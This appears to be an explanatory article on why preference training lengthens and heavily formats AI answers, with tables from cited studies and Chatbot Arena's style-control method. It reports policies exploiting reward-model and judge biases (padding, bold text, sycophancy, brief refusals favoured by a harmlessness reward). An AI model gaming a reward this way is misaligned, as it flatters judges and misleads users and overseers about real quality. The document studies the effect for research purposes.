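Suppose a reference model responds to a prompt with a short answer 60% of the time, a medium one 30% and a long one 10%. The reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these modest differences mean that raters choose the medium answer over the short one 62% of the time, and the long answer over the short one 73%.

The optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(score / β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With β at 0.25, the calculation is as follows:

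| Answer | Starting probability | Score | exp(score / 0.25) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 7% |
| Medium | 30% | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.22 | 27% |
| Long | 10% | 1 | 54.6 | 5.46 | 66% |

The longest answer goes from the least common to the most common. If the three answers have 100, 200 and 400 words, the average length rises from 160 words to about 325. With β at 1, the average would rise only to 196 words, and with β at 0.1, the policy would give the longest answer 98% of the time. The increase in length doesn't depend on any error in the reward model.

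Real policies can go further, because they can write answers longer than almost anything in the preference data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to train a small model to summarise the Reddit posts in TL;DR. The chosen summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, yet the policy's summaries doubled in length during training and ended up much longer than either. Similarly, raters slightly preferred summaries that reused the post's wording, and the overlap between the policy's summaries and the posts doubled.

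The researchers had hoped to prevent such effects by averaging the scores of five reward models, each built on a language model with a different random starting point. If each model's errors were random, averaging would cancel much of them out. But all five had learned to reward length, so the summaries still doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation pushes the policy towards answers unlike the training data, and on those answers all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

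Optimisation doesn't always lengthen answers. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that were factually consistent with news articles, its summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Making fewer claims leaves less room for error. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness and found that it slightly favoured shorter answers, with a correlation of about −0.3. Reinforcement learning with that reward alone did not make answers longer, perhaps because a brief refusal is often the most harmless reply. Whether answers get longer or shorter therefore depends on what the reward favours, and rewards for helpfulness usually favour length.

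### How much of the gain comes from length

A policy that writes longer answers after training may also write better ones. Singhal and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in their three settings. They trained 7-billion-parameter SFT models with PPO and compared the answers from before and after.

They grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the average reward rose within each group. A rise within a group can't come from a large change in length. They then averaged these rises, weighting larger groups more heavily, and compared the result with the overall rise in reward.

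They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content altogether. An answer scored

1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The score is 1 if the answer has exactly the target length and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. As a further comparison, they took eight answers from the SFT model and simply kept the longest.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
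|---|---|---|---|
| Average length after SFT, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length after length-only PPO | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Average length of the longest of eight SFT answers | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Rise in reward from ordinary PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise in reward at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
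| Win rate of ordinary PPO against SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of length-only PPO against SFT | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight against SFT | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Longer answers accounted for almost the entire rise in reward on WebGPT and nearly three-quarters of it on RLCD. The WebGPT estimate, which leaves 2% of the rise at equal length, is uncertain because answers grew so much that few length groups contained answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore tripled the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which kept WebGPT answers at 120 tokens, and repeated the analysis. With the stronger penalty, the share left at equal length was 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length the researchers allowed, so PPO had little room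 to gain reward by lengthening them.

The length-only run is the more surprising result. Its reward did not depend on whether answers were correct, yet it produced nearly the same win rates as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The judges were 12 simulated annotators based on OpenAI models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favour length themselves. The experiment shows that a higher win rate from such judges is weak evidence that a model has learned anything beyond writing more. Because no people judged the answers, it doesn't show that people would have been equally happy with both sets.

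The judges also did not simply reward the longest text. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only policy, but its win rate was 8 points lower. On RLCD the difference was 12 points. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model discourages padding, because the reference model would rarely write repetitive text, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing things in more detail. The results fit this idea. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, even though its answers were longer.

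These results come from small 2023 models trained with reward models that were not very accurate. With better reward models, more of the improvement may well remain when comparing answers of equal length.

### How DPO lengthens answers

DPO is sensitive to length for a different reason. Its implicit reward is based on the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, which is a sum over the answer's tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02, making each about 2% more probable, the sum is 2 for a 100-token answer and 8 for a 400-token answer.

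The implicit reward multiplies these sums by β. With β at 0.1, the short answer gets 0.2 and the long one 0.8, and the gap of 0.6 corresponds to a predicted preference of 65% for the long answer. Training has changed the log-probability per token by the same amount in both answers, so DPO's predicted preference comes entirely from the difference in length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives this length effect as the reason for replacing the sum with an average over tokens.

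Adding up tokens magnifies the effect of length in both directions. Small increases per token add up when a long answer is chosen, and small decreases add up when it is rejected, so the policy can learn to avoid long answers as easily as to produce them. It drifts towards longer answers because the chosen answer is longer more often than not, and the increases therefore outweigh the decreases. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a mathematical proof that DPO is sensitive to length, and a corrected version of the method that produced answers 10–40% shorter while improving performance.

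Park and colleagues measured this effect by training models with 2.8 billion parameters on HH and TL;DR and sampling 256 answers from each. The answers were on average about twice as long as those in the preference data, even though the chosen and rejected answers in that data differed in length by only a few tokens. Lower values of β led to longer answers, as in the worked example above.

On HH with β at 0.1, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's after a tenth of the first pass through the data. The win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, peaked at the same point. Further training made the answers longer and moved the policy further from the reference model, but did not raise the win rate. A second run with a length penalty improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO relies on length because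 it is easy to learn and the judge favours it, and then fails to learn subtler features of a good answer.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the implicit reward favoured length. It showed little or no connection with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers the trained policy had written. They conclude that DPO, like RLHF, exploits a reward that becomes unreliable on answers unlike the training data.

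Some of this connection between length and implicit reward probably comes from how the reward is calculated. A policy tends to pick tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. Each such token adds to the implicit reward on average, so the policy's longer answers tend to have a higher reward whether or not training favoured length. The 30–46% figure therefore probably reflects more than length bias. The doubling in length is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the implicit reward.

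Singhal and colleagues found that DPO made answers longer on all three of their datasets, but by less than PPO did. Average length rose from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

### When longer answers say more

The preference for longer answers may not be a bias, because longer answers often contain more information. A summary that is one sentence longer can include another important point, and someone who prefers it may be responding to that point rather than the length.

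Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took this problem seriously in one of the earliest applications of RLHF to language models. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens and had people compare the results with summaries by the posts' own authors. The models learned to use more of the available space than the authors did. To estimate how much this had helped, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the comparisons. It can be written as

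P(A chosen over B) = σ( s(A) − s(B) + c × log(length of A / length of B) )

where s is the strength of the model or person that wrote the summary and c measures the effect of length. If both summaries have the same length, the logarithm is zero, and the formula gives the preference one would expect from the difference in strength alone.

Controlling for length in this way lowered the preference for the RLHF models' summaries by about 5 points. People would still have preferred the larger model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. This result is much more favourable than the one for WebGPT, and it rests on choices by people whom OpenAI had trained carefully. The 48-token limit also helped, because it stopped summaries from growing longer.

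Even the 5 points may not all be bias. Raters also scored the summaries for coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models beat the imitation-trained ones on all four, especially coverage. If a longer summary wins because it covers more, controlling for length removes part of a real improvement along with any bias.

In the same project, raters gave the first three sentences of news articles an average mark of 6.23 out of 7 as summaries, but only 5.54 to the highlights that the news site had published. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and the researchers estimated that their mark would have been 5.68 after adjusting for length. They then read 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the three sentences. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of them and included information that wasn't in the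 article in 10. The raters had good reasons for preferring the longer text, even though length statistically accounted for most of their preference.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from information experimentally. They treat the quality a judge sees in an answer as the sum of "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. They had GPT-4 answer questions under various instructions and then judge those answers against its ordinary ones.

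Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details lost by a wide margin. But when the researchers asked for comprehensive answers, these tended to beat ordinary ones, which in turn tended to beat concise ones. When they told GPT-4 to be detailed, relevant and logical, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose to 70%, even though it was only including more of what it already knew.

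This suggests that a capable judge responds mainly to what the extra text contains. A reward model may be easier to fool. Eisenstein and colleagues print a wordy reply that did not respond to the user, yet every reward model in a group scored it as good. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, so their experiments don't establish that people react the same way. In one of their examples, people preferred a concise answer, while GPT-4 chose one several hundred words longer.

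Their measure of information, conditional entropy, also doesn't distinguish between facts the user needs and facts that are merely new. The eight-bullet answer about the wine stain includes a section on preventing future stains. The section is accurate, on topic and not repetitive, so it adds information by this measure. But someone with a fresh stain didn't ask for it and has to read past it. A judge who compares two answers without needing either has little reason to mind the extra section.

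Preference data alone can't show how much of a preference for longer answers is justified. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as partly informative about quality, and note that many different reward functions can explain the same choices. One may reward length itself, while another may reward the information that longer answers usually contain. These two functions rank ordinary answers the same way but differ on padded ones, which are rare in the data until a policy starts producing them.

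Training can also improve answers and lengthen them excessively at the same time. Hu and colleagues compared open Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters before and after DPO. DPO raised the models' win rates even when the researchers compared their answers only with reference answers of similar length, but the gain was larger when the researchers did not control for length.

### Reasoning that gets longer

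Many current models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but for a different reason. When a program checks only the final answer, the reward doesn't depend on how thorough the text looks. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) includes a school problem that asks how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. The program accepts $75 whether the model wrote one line of working or fifty. More working raises the expected reward only if it makes the right answer more likely, as it often does when a problem takes many steps.

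Reasoning can still become longer than necessary. *Not All Tokens Matter* reports that ordinary PPO led to very long outputs on MATH500 and AIME2024, two sets of difficult mathematics problems, while a reward designed to discourage unimportant tokens kept outputs much shorter throughout training. The extra length seems to arise because a simple correctness check doesn't penalise it. In RLHF, by contrast, the reward model may score longer answers higher.

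Both kinds of growth can occur in the same model, since developers now often combine the two kinds of reward. Average output length therefore means little unless it is clear whether it includes the reasoning. Many chat products keep the reasoning separate or show only a summary, so a change in its length may not affect the length of the answer the user reads.

### What newer measurements show

More recent experiments suggest that preference training doesn't always make answers longer. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares 12 preference-training methods on ArenaHard, a set of demanding user prompts. Each method was applied to a model that had only gone through SFT and to an instruction-tuned model. DPO cut average length from 1,254 to 921 tokens in the SFT model and from 580 to 533 in the instruction-tuned one, while win rates against an early version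 of GPT-4 rose from 10% to 39% and from 38% to 54%, respectively. From each starting point, 10 of the 12 methods shortened the answers. One of the exceptions, CPO, lengthened them in both cases, to 1,588 and 631 tokens.

Starting length may explain the difference from the earlier results. Singhal and colleagues began with models whose answers averaged between 59 and 203 tokens, where a little more detail could easily help. An SFT model that writes 1,254 tokens and wins only 10% of its comparisons is probably rambling, so raters or judges would have good reason to prefer something shorter. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the reward for length levels off. The instruction-tuned model had probably been through preference training before, so its answers may already have reached their full length.

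The source of the preference labels also affects answer length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two models trained with DPO. For one, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair was better. For the other, the researchers labelled the answers by the size of the model that wrote them. On the same test prompts, the model trained on GPT-4o's judgements wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average. The researchers think the likely cause is GPT-4o's bias towards longer answers.

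Assistants still write much more than people do. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compares people's replies on two forums with replies by instruction-tuned models to the same prompts. People averaged 104 words on Reddit and 126 on StackExchange, while the models averaged 202 and 287. The models' Reddit average may be too low, because the researchers cut those replies off at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. These figures don't isolate the effect of preference training, since the models had also learned from example answers, and people who reply on forums in their spare time have their own reasons to be brief.

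## Why training makes answers more heavily formatted

Optimisation can enlarge a slight preference for bold text or lists, just as it can for length. Formatting is easier to isolate than length because researchers can remove it without changing the words, and so test whether layout alone affects a choice. In such tests, GPT-4 and most reward models strongly favour bold text and lists. People also tend to choose formatted answers, sometimes for good reasons, but the strength of their preference is less certain.

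### One answer in two layouts

Here is an invented answer to the question about the wine stain, in plain prose:

> Blot the stain with a clean cloth, without rubbing. Rinse it from the back with cold water. Dab on a mixture of washing-up liquid and hydrogen peroxide and wait half an hour. Then wash the shirt as usual and let it air-dry, because a tumble dryer can set any remaining stain.

Here it is again with headings, bold text and bullets:

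> #### Before washing
> - **Blot** the stain with a clean cloth, without rubbing.
> - **Rinse** it from the back with cold water.
> - **Dab on** a mixture of washing-up liquid and hydrogen peroxide.
> - **Wait** half an hour.
>
> #### For the wash itself
> - **Use your normal programme.**
> - **Let the shirt dry in the air**, because a tumble dryer can set any stain that is left.

Both versions give the same advice in the same words, except that the second drops "and" twice. A rater can see at a glance that the second has six short instructions, and someone holding a wet shirt can easily find their place in it again. It may also seem more thorough to the rater, though it contains nothing extra. The layout doesn't show whether hydrogen peroxide is safe for the fabric.

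A reward model receives formatting as Markdown marks (here 24 asterisks, six hyphens and two sets of hash signs), not as the layout they produce. It can learn how often raters chose answers with such marks, and for which kinds of prompt. It might learn that lists suit instructions, or the simpler rule that bold text deserves a higher score for every prompt.

Reward models can detect formatting marks. *SteerRM* (2026) identifies internal features that respond to the double asterisks around bold words in texts as different as an interview and a property advert. These features appear in the early layers and are similar across models.

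RM-Bench tests whether reward models rely on length or formatting when they judge answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the test contains each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. A pair is "easy" when the correct answer has the more elaborate style and "hard" when the wrong answer does. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

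### How strongly judges favour formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, the most detailed study of the subject, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". For each pattern except length, they collected 200 answers that contained it, written by seven open models, and made a second version of each answer with only the pattern removed. A judge with no preference would choose each version about half the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half.

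| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

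All six judges favoured bold text, but their preferences differed on emojis and exclamation marks, so reward models don't favour every kind of decoration. The implicit reward of Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, favoured bold text in only 37.5% of pairs. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, favours lists more strongly than the original does.

GPT-4's figure for lists is slightly uncertain. A breakdown in the same paper gives 44.5% wins, 53% ties and 2.5% losses, which works out at 71% if each tie counts as half a win. GPT-4 rated the two versions equal in just over half of the comparisons, but when it preferred one, it nearly always chose the list.

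Formatting can also outweigh content. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but switched to A once it had bold text or a list. In one example, the task was to find the length of the shadow cast by a 60-metre building when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers were correct, and B was slightly more rigorous. These are only two selected examples, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

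These judges date from 2024, but several later ones have the same preference. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. They chose Markdown more often than prose, by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o was close to neutral, at 10 points.

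Zhang and colleagues took their evidence about human preferences from 49,865 votes on Chatbot Arena, and did not ask people to judge their altered pairs. Lists appeared in 38.8% of chosen answers and 31.7% of rejected ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. People may not have chosen these answers for their formatting, because the answers also differed in content and better models may use more formatting.

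Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, reduced this problem by accounting for which model wrote each answer. They analysed 137,113 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare chatbots. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning when other formatting was equal, which would turn an even contest into a 54% chance. After they also accounted for length and language, the odds were 11% higher, or a 53% chance. Lists had a weaker link with winning, and it nearly disappeared after this adjustment. The votes still can't prove that bold text caused the wins, because answers from the same model also vary in quality.

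### Testing people and models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had both people and models judge altered pairs. They studied five features of model-written text:

- length, meaning extra words that add little
- structure, mainly the use of lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones

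GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it. The researchers compared these two versions and left out the original, so that both would contain any accidental effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The raters were online workers, except for vagueness, where three of the researchers judged the pairs because the questions needed expertise.

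Four reward models and three LLM judges then compared the same answers. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs, a measure the researchers call miscalibration, and on more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and people chose it about as often, with the two disagreeing on only 12.6% of pairs. They differed much more on length, where reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in only 33.7%. These raters liked lists but disliked padding, so a reward model's preference for formatting may match people's tastes even where its preference for length does not.

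Soumik's human comparison suggests a much weaker preference. Two annotators judged 30 of his pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs. Sixty human judgements are too few to distinguish 57% from no preference, but a true rate of 90% would be unlikely to produce this result. Part of the gap between the two studies may arise because Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers "more structured", which could improve their organisation as well as add list marks.

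### From a slight skew to a strong preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the altered pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. This suggests that reward models learn the features as shortcuts, but the researchers did not test this by varying the training data.

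Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, and removed the pairs containing the formatting pattern they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which a formatted answer beat an otherwise identical unformatted one, trained a reward model on the mixture, and tested it on their 200 altered pairs.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
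|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset has about 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is only about 500. So few are enough because the answers in each added pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can learn only about formatting from them, and no other pair contradicts them. Ordinary data is less one-sided because formatted answers sometimes lose.

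Ordinary preference data can still produce a strong bias toward formatting. When the researchers left the formatted answers in UltraFeedback and added nothing, the reward model chose answers with bold text in 89% of the altered pairs and answers with lists in 92.5%. Yet in a standard version of this dataset, bold text appears in only 3.2% of chosen answers and 2.6% of rejected ones.

Zhang and colleagues first used best-of-n sampling to test how much of this preference reaches the answers users see, with a reward model trained on added pairs of both kinds. When Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote one answer per prompt, 42.8% of its answers contained bold text and 57.1% contained lists. When it wrote 256 answers per prompt and only the one the reward model scored highest was kept, the figures rose to 51.9% and 64.4%. Formatting also increased with the reward model trained without the added pairs.

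Best-of-n only selects from what the model already writes, whereas training changes what it writes. For DPO, the policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a preference pair. The researchers built these pairs either once for all prompts or in three rounds, with the policy writing new answers each round. They also ran PPO. All runs started from the same SFT model, as did two models from other projects, RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, whose developers had not deliberately added biased pairs.

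| Training after SFT | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| RLHFlow, DPO in rounds | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Training in several rounds increased formatting more than a single round did, because the reward model kept scoring the policy's latest answers. The researchers also replaced the reference model after each round, so the penalty for diverging from it no longer kept the policy close to the original model.

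Three rounds of DPO also raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers, from 10.2% to 33.1%. Its score barely changed on a coding test and rose from 76.9% to 80.5% on a school mathematics test. The correction doesn't adjust for formatting, so GPT-4's bias toward bold text may account for some of the higher win rate, though the experiment can't show how much.

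### What comes from examples and what from preferences

All the models in the last table share a starting point, so comparing them helps separate the effects of SFT and preference training. The SFT model already used lists in 27% of its answers, about half the share for RLHFlow and OpenRLHF. It used almost no bold text, so nearly all the bold text in those two models' answers comes from preference training.

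How much formatting preference training adds depends on the starting model. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found bold text in 86.9% of answers from Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and in 90.9% and 96.4% of answers from two versions with further preference training. Most of the formatting was there before the extra training, but Google's own post-training may have included preferences as well as examples.

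In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two newer models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through each training stage. Many of the differences in how the two models format answers became pronounced during SFT. Later training widened the gap in their use of headings but narrowed the gap in list density. Because the study compared the models with each other, we can't tell from it what share of the formatting each stage added.

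When 18 models were compared on the same open-ended prompts, two answers from the same model differed by an average of 0.08 on a measure of heading use, while answers from different models differed by 0.40. Models therefore have distinct ways of formatting answers to the same prompts, and preference training evidently has not pushed them all towards one style.

Some of the tendency to format heavily comes from the base model. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write on ten essay topics. The base model produced 28 Markdown features and the instruction-tuned one only 5, although the latter wrote slightly more words. This is a small test of one model, and essays are normally in prose, but it shows that post-training can also remove formatting.

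How much of the formatting comes from SFT and how much from preference training depends heavily on the SFT examples. The distinction blurs when another chat model writes those examples, because the new model can learn by imitation the formatting that the older one acquired from preference training.

### Why people choose formatted answers

One possible reason people prefer heavily formatted answers is that headings and bullets make an answer easier to scan. Another is that they make it look orderly and complete, whatever it contains. People may also associate careful layout with careful work, since a writer who has sorted material under headings has usually thought about it.

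All three explanations remain largely conjecture. The altered pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggest that presentation itself affects people's choices, but they are consistent with all three. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked raters to explain each choice in writing, but they counted only the choices in their results.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was linked much more weakly to votes in multi-turn conversations. That would make sense if layout mattered most at first glance, but users decide whether to continue a conversation, so longer ones may differ in other ways. A better test of scanning would time people finding a fact in formatted and plain versions of an answer. To test the other two reasons, researchers could ask readers how much an answer covers, or check whether they miss more errors when an answer is neatly laid out.

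Easier scanning probably doesn't explain why an LLM judge prefers formatted answers, because the judge processes every token whether or not some are bold. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's reversals to readability, but GPT-4 has more likely learned that people associate formatting with good answers.

Formatting still has clear practical uses. Numbered steps help when the order matters and the reader keeps looking away to carry them out. A table helps someone compare three phones by price, weight and battery life, because each property has its own column. Code needs a separate block to preserve its spacing and show what to copy. Zilinskas and colleagues found no clear link between code blocks and votes when they considered formatting alone, but code blocks can't affect the choice if both answers to a programming question use them.

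Lists are less suited to arguments, because splitting an argument into bullets tends to remove words like "because" and "unless" that connect its parts. Very short answers also gain little from formatting. In one AlpacaEval example that asked for a headline's category, both answers were "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the one in bold. Markdown can also make an answer worse when a program doesn't render it, since the reader then sees the asterisks.

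### Retraining on altered pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct their reward models. For each feature, they took training pairs in which neither answer had it and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, so that only the worse answer had the feature. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary Chatbot Arena examples.

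Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 points. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error.

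For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, a change that was also within the margin of error. The reward models had already chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and the new pairs taught them to choose those answers less often, which could explain the rise. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to score formatting separately from quality. This brought its preference for bold text and lists close to 50%, which removes the bias when the content is identical but also ignores any help the layout gives the reader.

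## How to compare models when length and formatting sway the judge

Length and formatting also affect the comparisons that rank finished models. A model that wins most of its comparisons may be more capable than its rivals, or it may just write longer and more heavily formatted answers. Evaluators usually correct for this by estimating how much length and formatting add to an answer's chance of winning, then removing that amount from each model's score. This correction can change a ranking considerably, but it doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding.

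### From blind votes to scores

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, whose votes supplied some of the evidence in earlier sections. LMSYS, a research group with roots at UC Berkeley, launched the site in 2023. It later became a company, first under the name LMArena and now as Arena, and its leaderboard for ordinary chat is Text Arena. The ranking works as follows:

1. A user types a prompt. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them.
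2. The user picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad.
3. The site reveals the models' names. Any vote after that doesn't count, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm.
4. Arena cleans the data. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter for conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, which make up less than 4% of votes. Another filter thins out very common prompts and removes around 10%.
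5. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes, which gives each language model a score.

The scores use the same scale as chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Hiding the models' names stops users from favouring a company they like, but length and layout can still sway them.

### Adding style to the calculation

LMSYS's August 2024 blog post *Does style matter?* illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. One is accurate but terse, while the other is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery answers in attractive Markdown. An ordinary score combines substance and style in one number, so the two models could get the same score.

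LMSYS's solution, style control, gives each style feature a score of its own, much as if it were another contestant:

P(A chosen over B) = σ( s(A) − s(B) + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄ )

Here s is a model's strength. The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headings and bold text, and each c measures how much that difference sways the judge. Stiennon and colleagues used the same approach in 2020 to correct for summary length alone.

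LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. LMSYS then normalises the result so that the coefficients for different features are comparable.

The calculation can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. Suppose two models win equally often overall, but each does better when its answer is the longer one. The models' strengths can't explain that pattern, so it must come from length or something that accompanies it.

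LMSYS estimated the coefficients with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation. If LMSYS did so, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, in relative terms, has a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even match (σ(0.249)), equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on the leaderboard. If the coefficient applied to the raw ratio instead, an answer twice as long as its rival would have only a 52% chance.

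Formatting has a much smaller effect than length. Increasing lists, headings and bold text by one standard deviation each would together raise a 50% chance of winning to just under 52%. The formatting coefficients are larger when the calculation leaves out length, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting and the calculation then attributes some of the effect of length to it. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting secondary. Votes on the French site Compar:IA were also only weakly linked to bold text after an adjustment for length.

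### Which models rose and fell

The models in LMSYS's analysis are now obsolete, but the changes in rank show how much difference the correction can make:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

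LMSYS treated models as tied when their scores were too close to separate reliably, so five models could share sixth place. When scores are this close, a modest change in score can move a model many places.

Correcting for length and formatting lowers the score of a model whose answers are usually longer or more formatted than its opponents'. For example, two models might each win half of their matches against each other, although one typically writes answers a standard deviation longer. The extra length gives that model an advantage of 0.249 in log-odds, so the other must be stronger by the same amount to win half the matches. After the correction, the model with shorter answers leads by 43 Elo points.

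Correcting for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus more than correcting for length did, even though length has a much larger coefficient. A correction's effect on a particular model depends on how that model writes as well as on the coefficient, and Opus probably used less Markdown than its rivals. The two corrections also overlap, so their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects.

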